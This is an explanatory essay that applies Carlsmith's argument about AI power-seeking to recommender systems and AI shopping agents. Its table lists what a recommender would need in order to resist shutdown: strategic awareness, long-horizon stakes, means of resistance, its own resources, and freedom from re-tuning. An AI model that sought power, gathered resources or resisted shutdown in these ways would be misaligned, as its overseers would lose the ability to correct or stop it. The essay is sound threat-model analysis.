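Ranking models used to learn mostly from users' immediate responses. Carlsmith thinks short-term objectives give a system less reason to seek power, because it has less time to gain power and use it. But he expects demand for systems with longer-term objectives, and some of that demand has appeared in recommenders. In 2023, engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, described a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to shorten the time before users next open the app. They reported that the company had fully launched it. This objective gives the system a longer horizon but no new actions.

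Recommender systems also now use language-model technology. Kuaishou's OneRec, introduced in 2025, generates a selection of videos directly instead of passing candidates through a series of separate programs. Its training includes reinforcement learning against a model of what users prefer, and Kuaishou reported using it for about a quarter of requests. In January 2026, X published code for a ranking model based on the design of Grok, xAI's language model. X said it had removed all the features that engineers used to write by hand. The code still uses weights to combine the model's predictions, so engineers can still control how much each prediction counts.

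Borrowing a language model's design doesn't give these systems strategic awareness. X's ranking model learns from records of engagement, which give it no more information about data centres than its predecessors had. Training on large amounts of text, by contrast, is badly suited to limiting what a system understands about its own situation, as Carlsmith notes. Kuaishou has also deployed a version of OneRec that reasons in words before it picks videos, but that reasoning is about what the viewer might like, not about power or its own situation.

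| What recommenders lack | Change that would supply it | Deployed? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic awareness | Plans that draw on knowledge of power and of the system's own situation | No known case, though some models now reason in words |
| A stake in staying switched on | A score that covers weeks or months | Partly, in training on return visits |
| A way to resist | Tools that affect engineers, servers or updates | No known case |
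| Resources of their own | An account that the system can fill, spend from and defend | No known case |
| Freedom from re-tuning | An operator that can't or won't change the system | No, though operators sometimes refuse particular changes |

A longer time horizon and broader knowledge could improve a recommender's feed, so companies have commercial reasons to add both. But a recommender doesn't need a bank account or control of its servers to order posts. Recommenders may therefore gain more reason to resist shutdown, and more knowledge of what shutdown is, without gaining the ability to resist it.

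The means are more likely to come from products that act as well as recommend. Advertising platforms already run software that sets the bid for each advertisement within a budget chosen by the advertiser. In 2025 Amazon began testing Buy for Me, which uses AI to buy a product from another shop's website when a customer asks. Both kinds of software spend other people's money and can't save any of it for purposes of their own. An assistant that could choose suppliers, keep a balance and pay for its own computing power would have much more of what the table lists.

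Recommendation would then be one part of a larger agent. Carlsmith describes how a company might automate its chief executive's planning with several simpler systems. One predicts how a plan will affect earnings, another generates plans that score well on that prediction, a third predicts whether people would judge a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. Together they can plan with strategic awareness, even though none of them needs it individually. A ranking model could be a component of such a system with no more strategic awareness than it has today, so engineers would have to examine the whole system to find out whether it was strategically aware.
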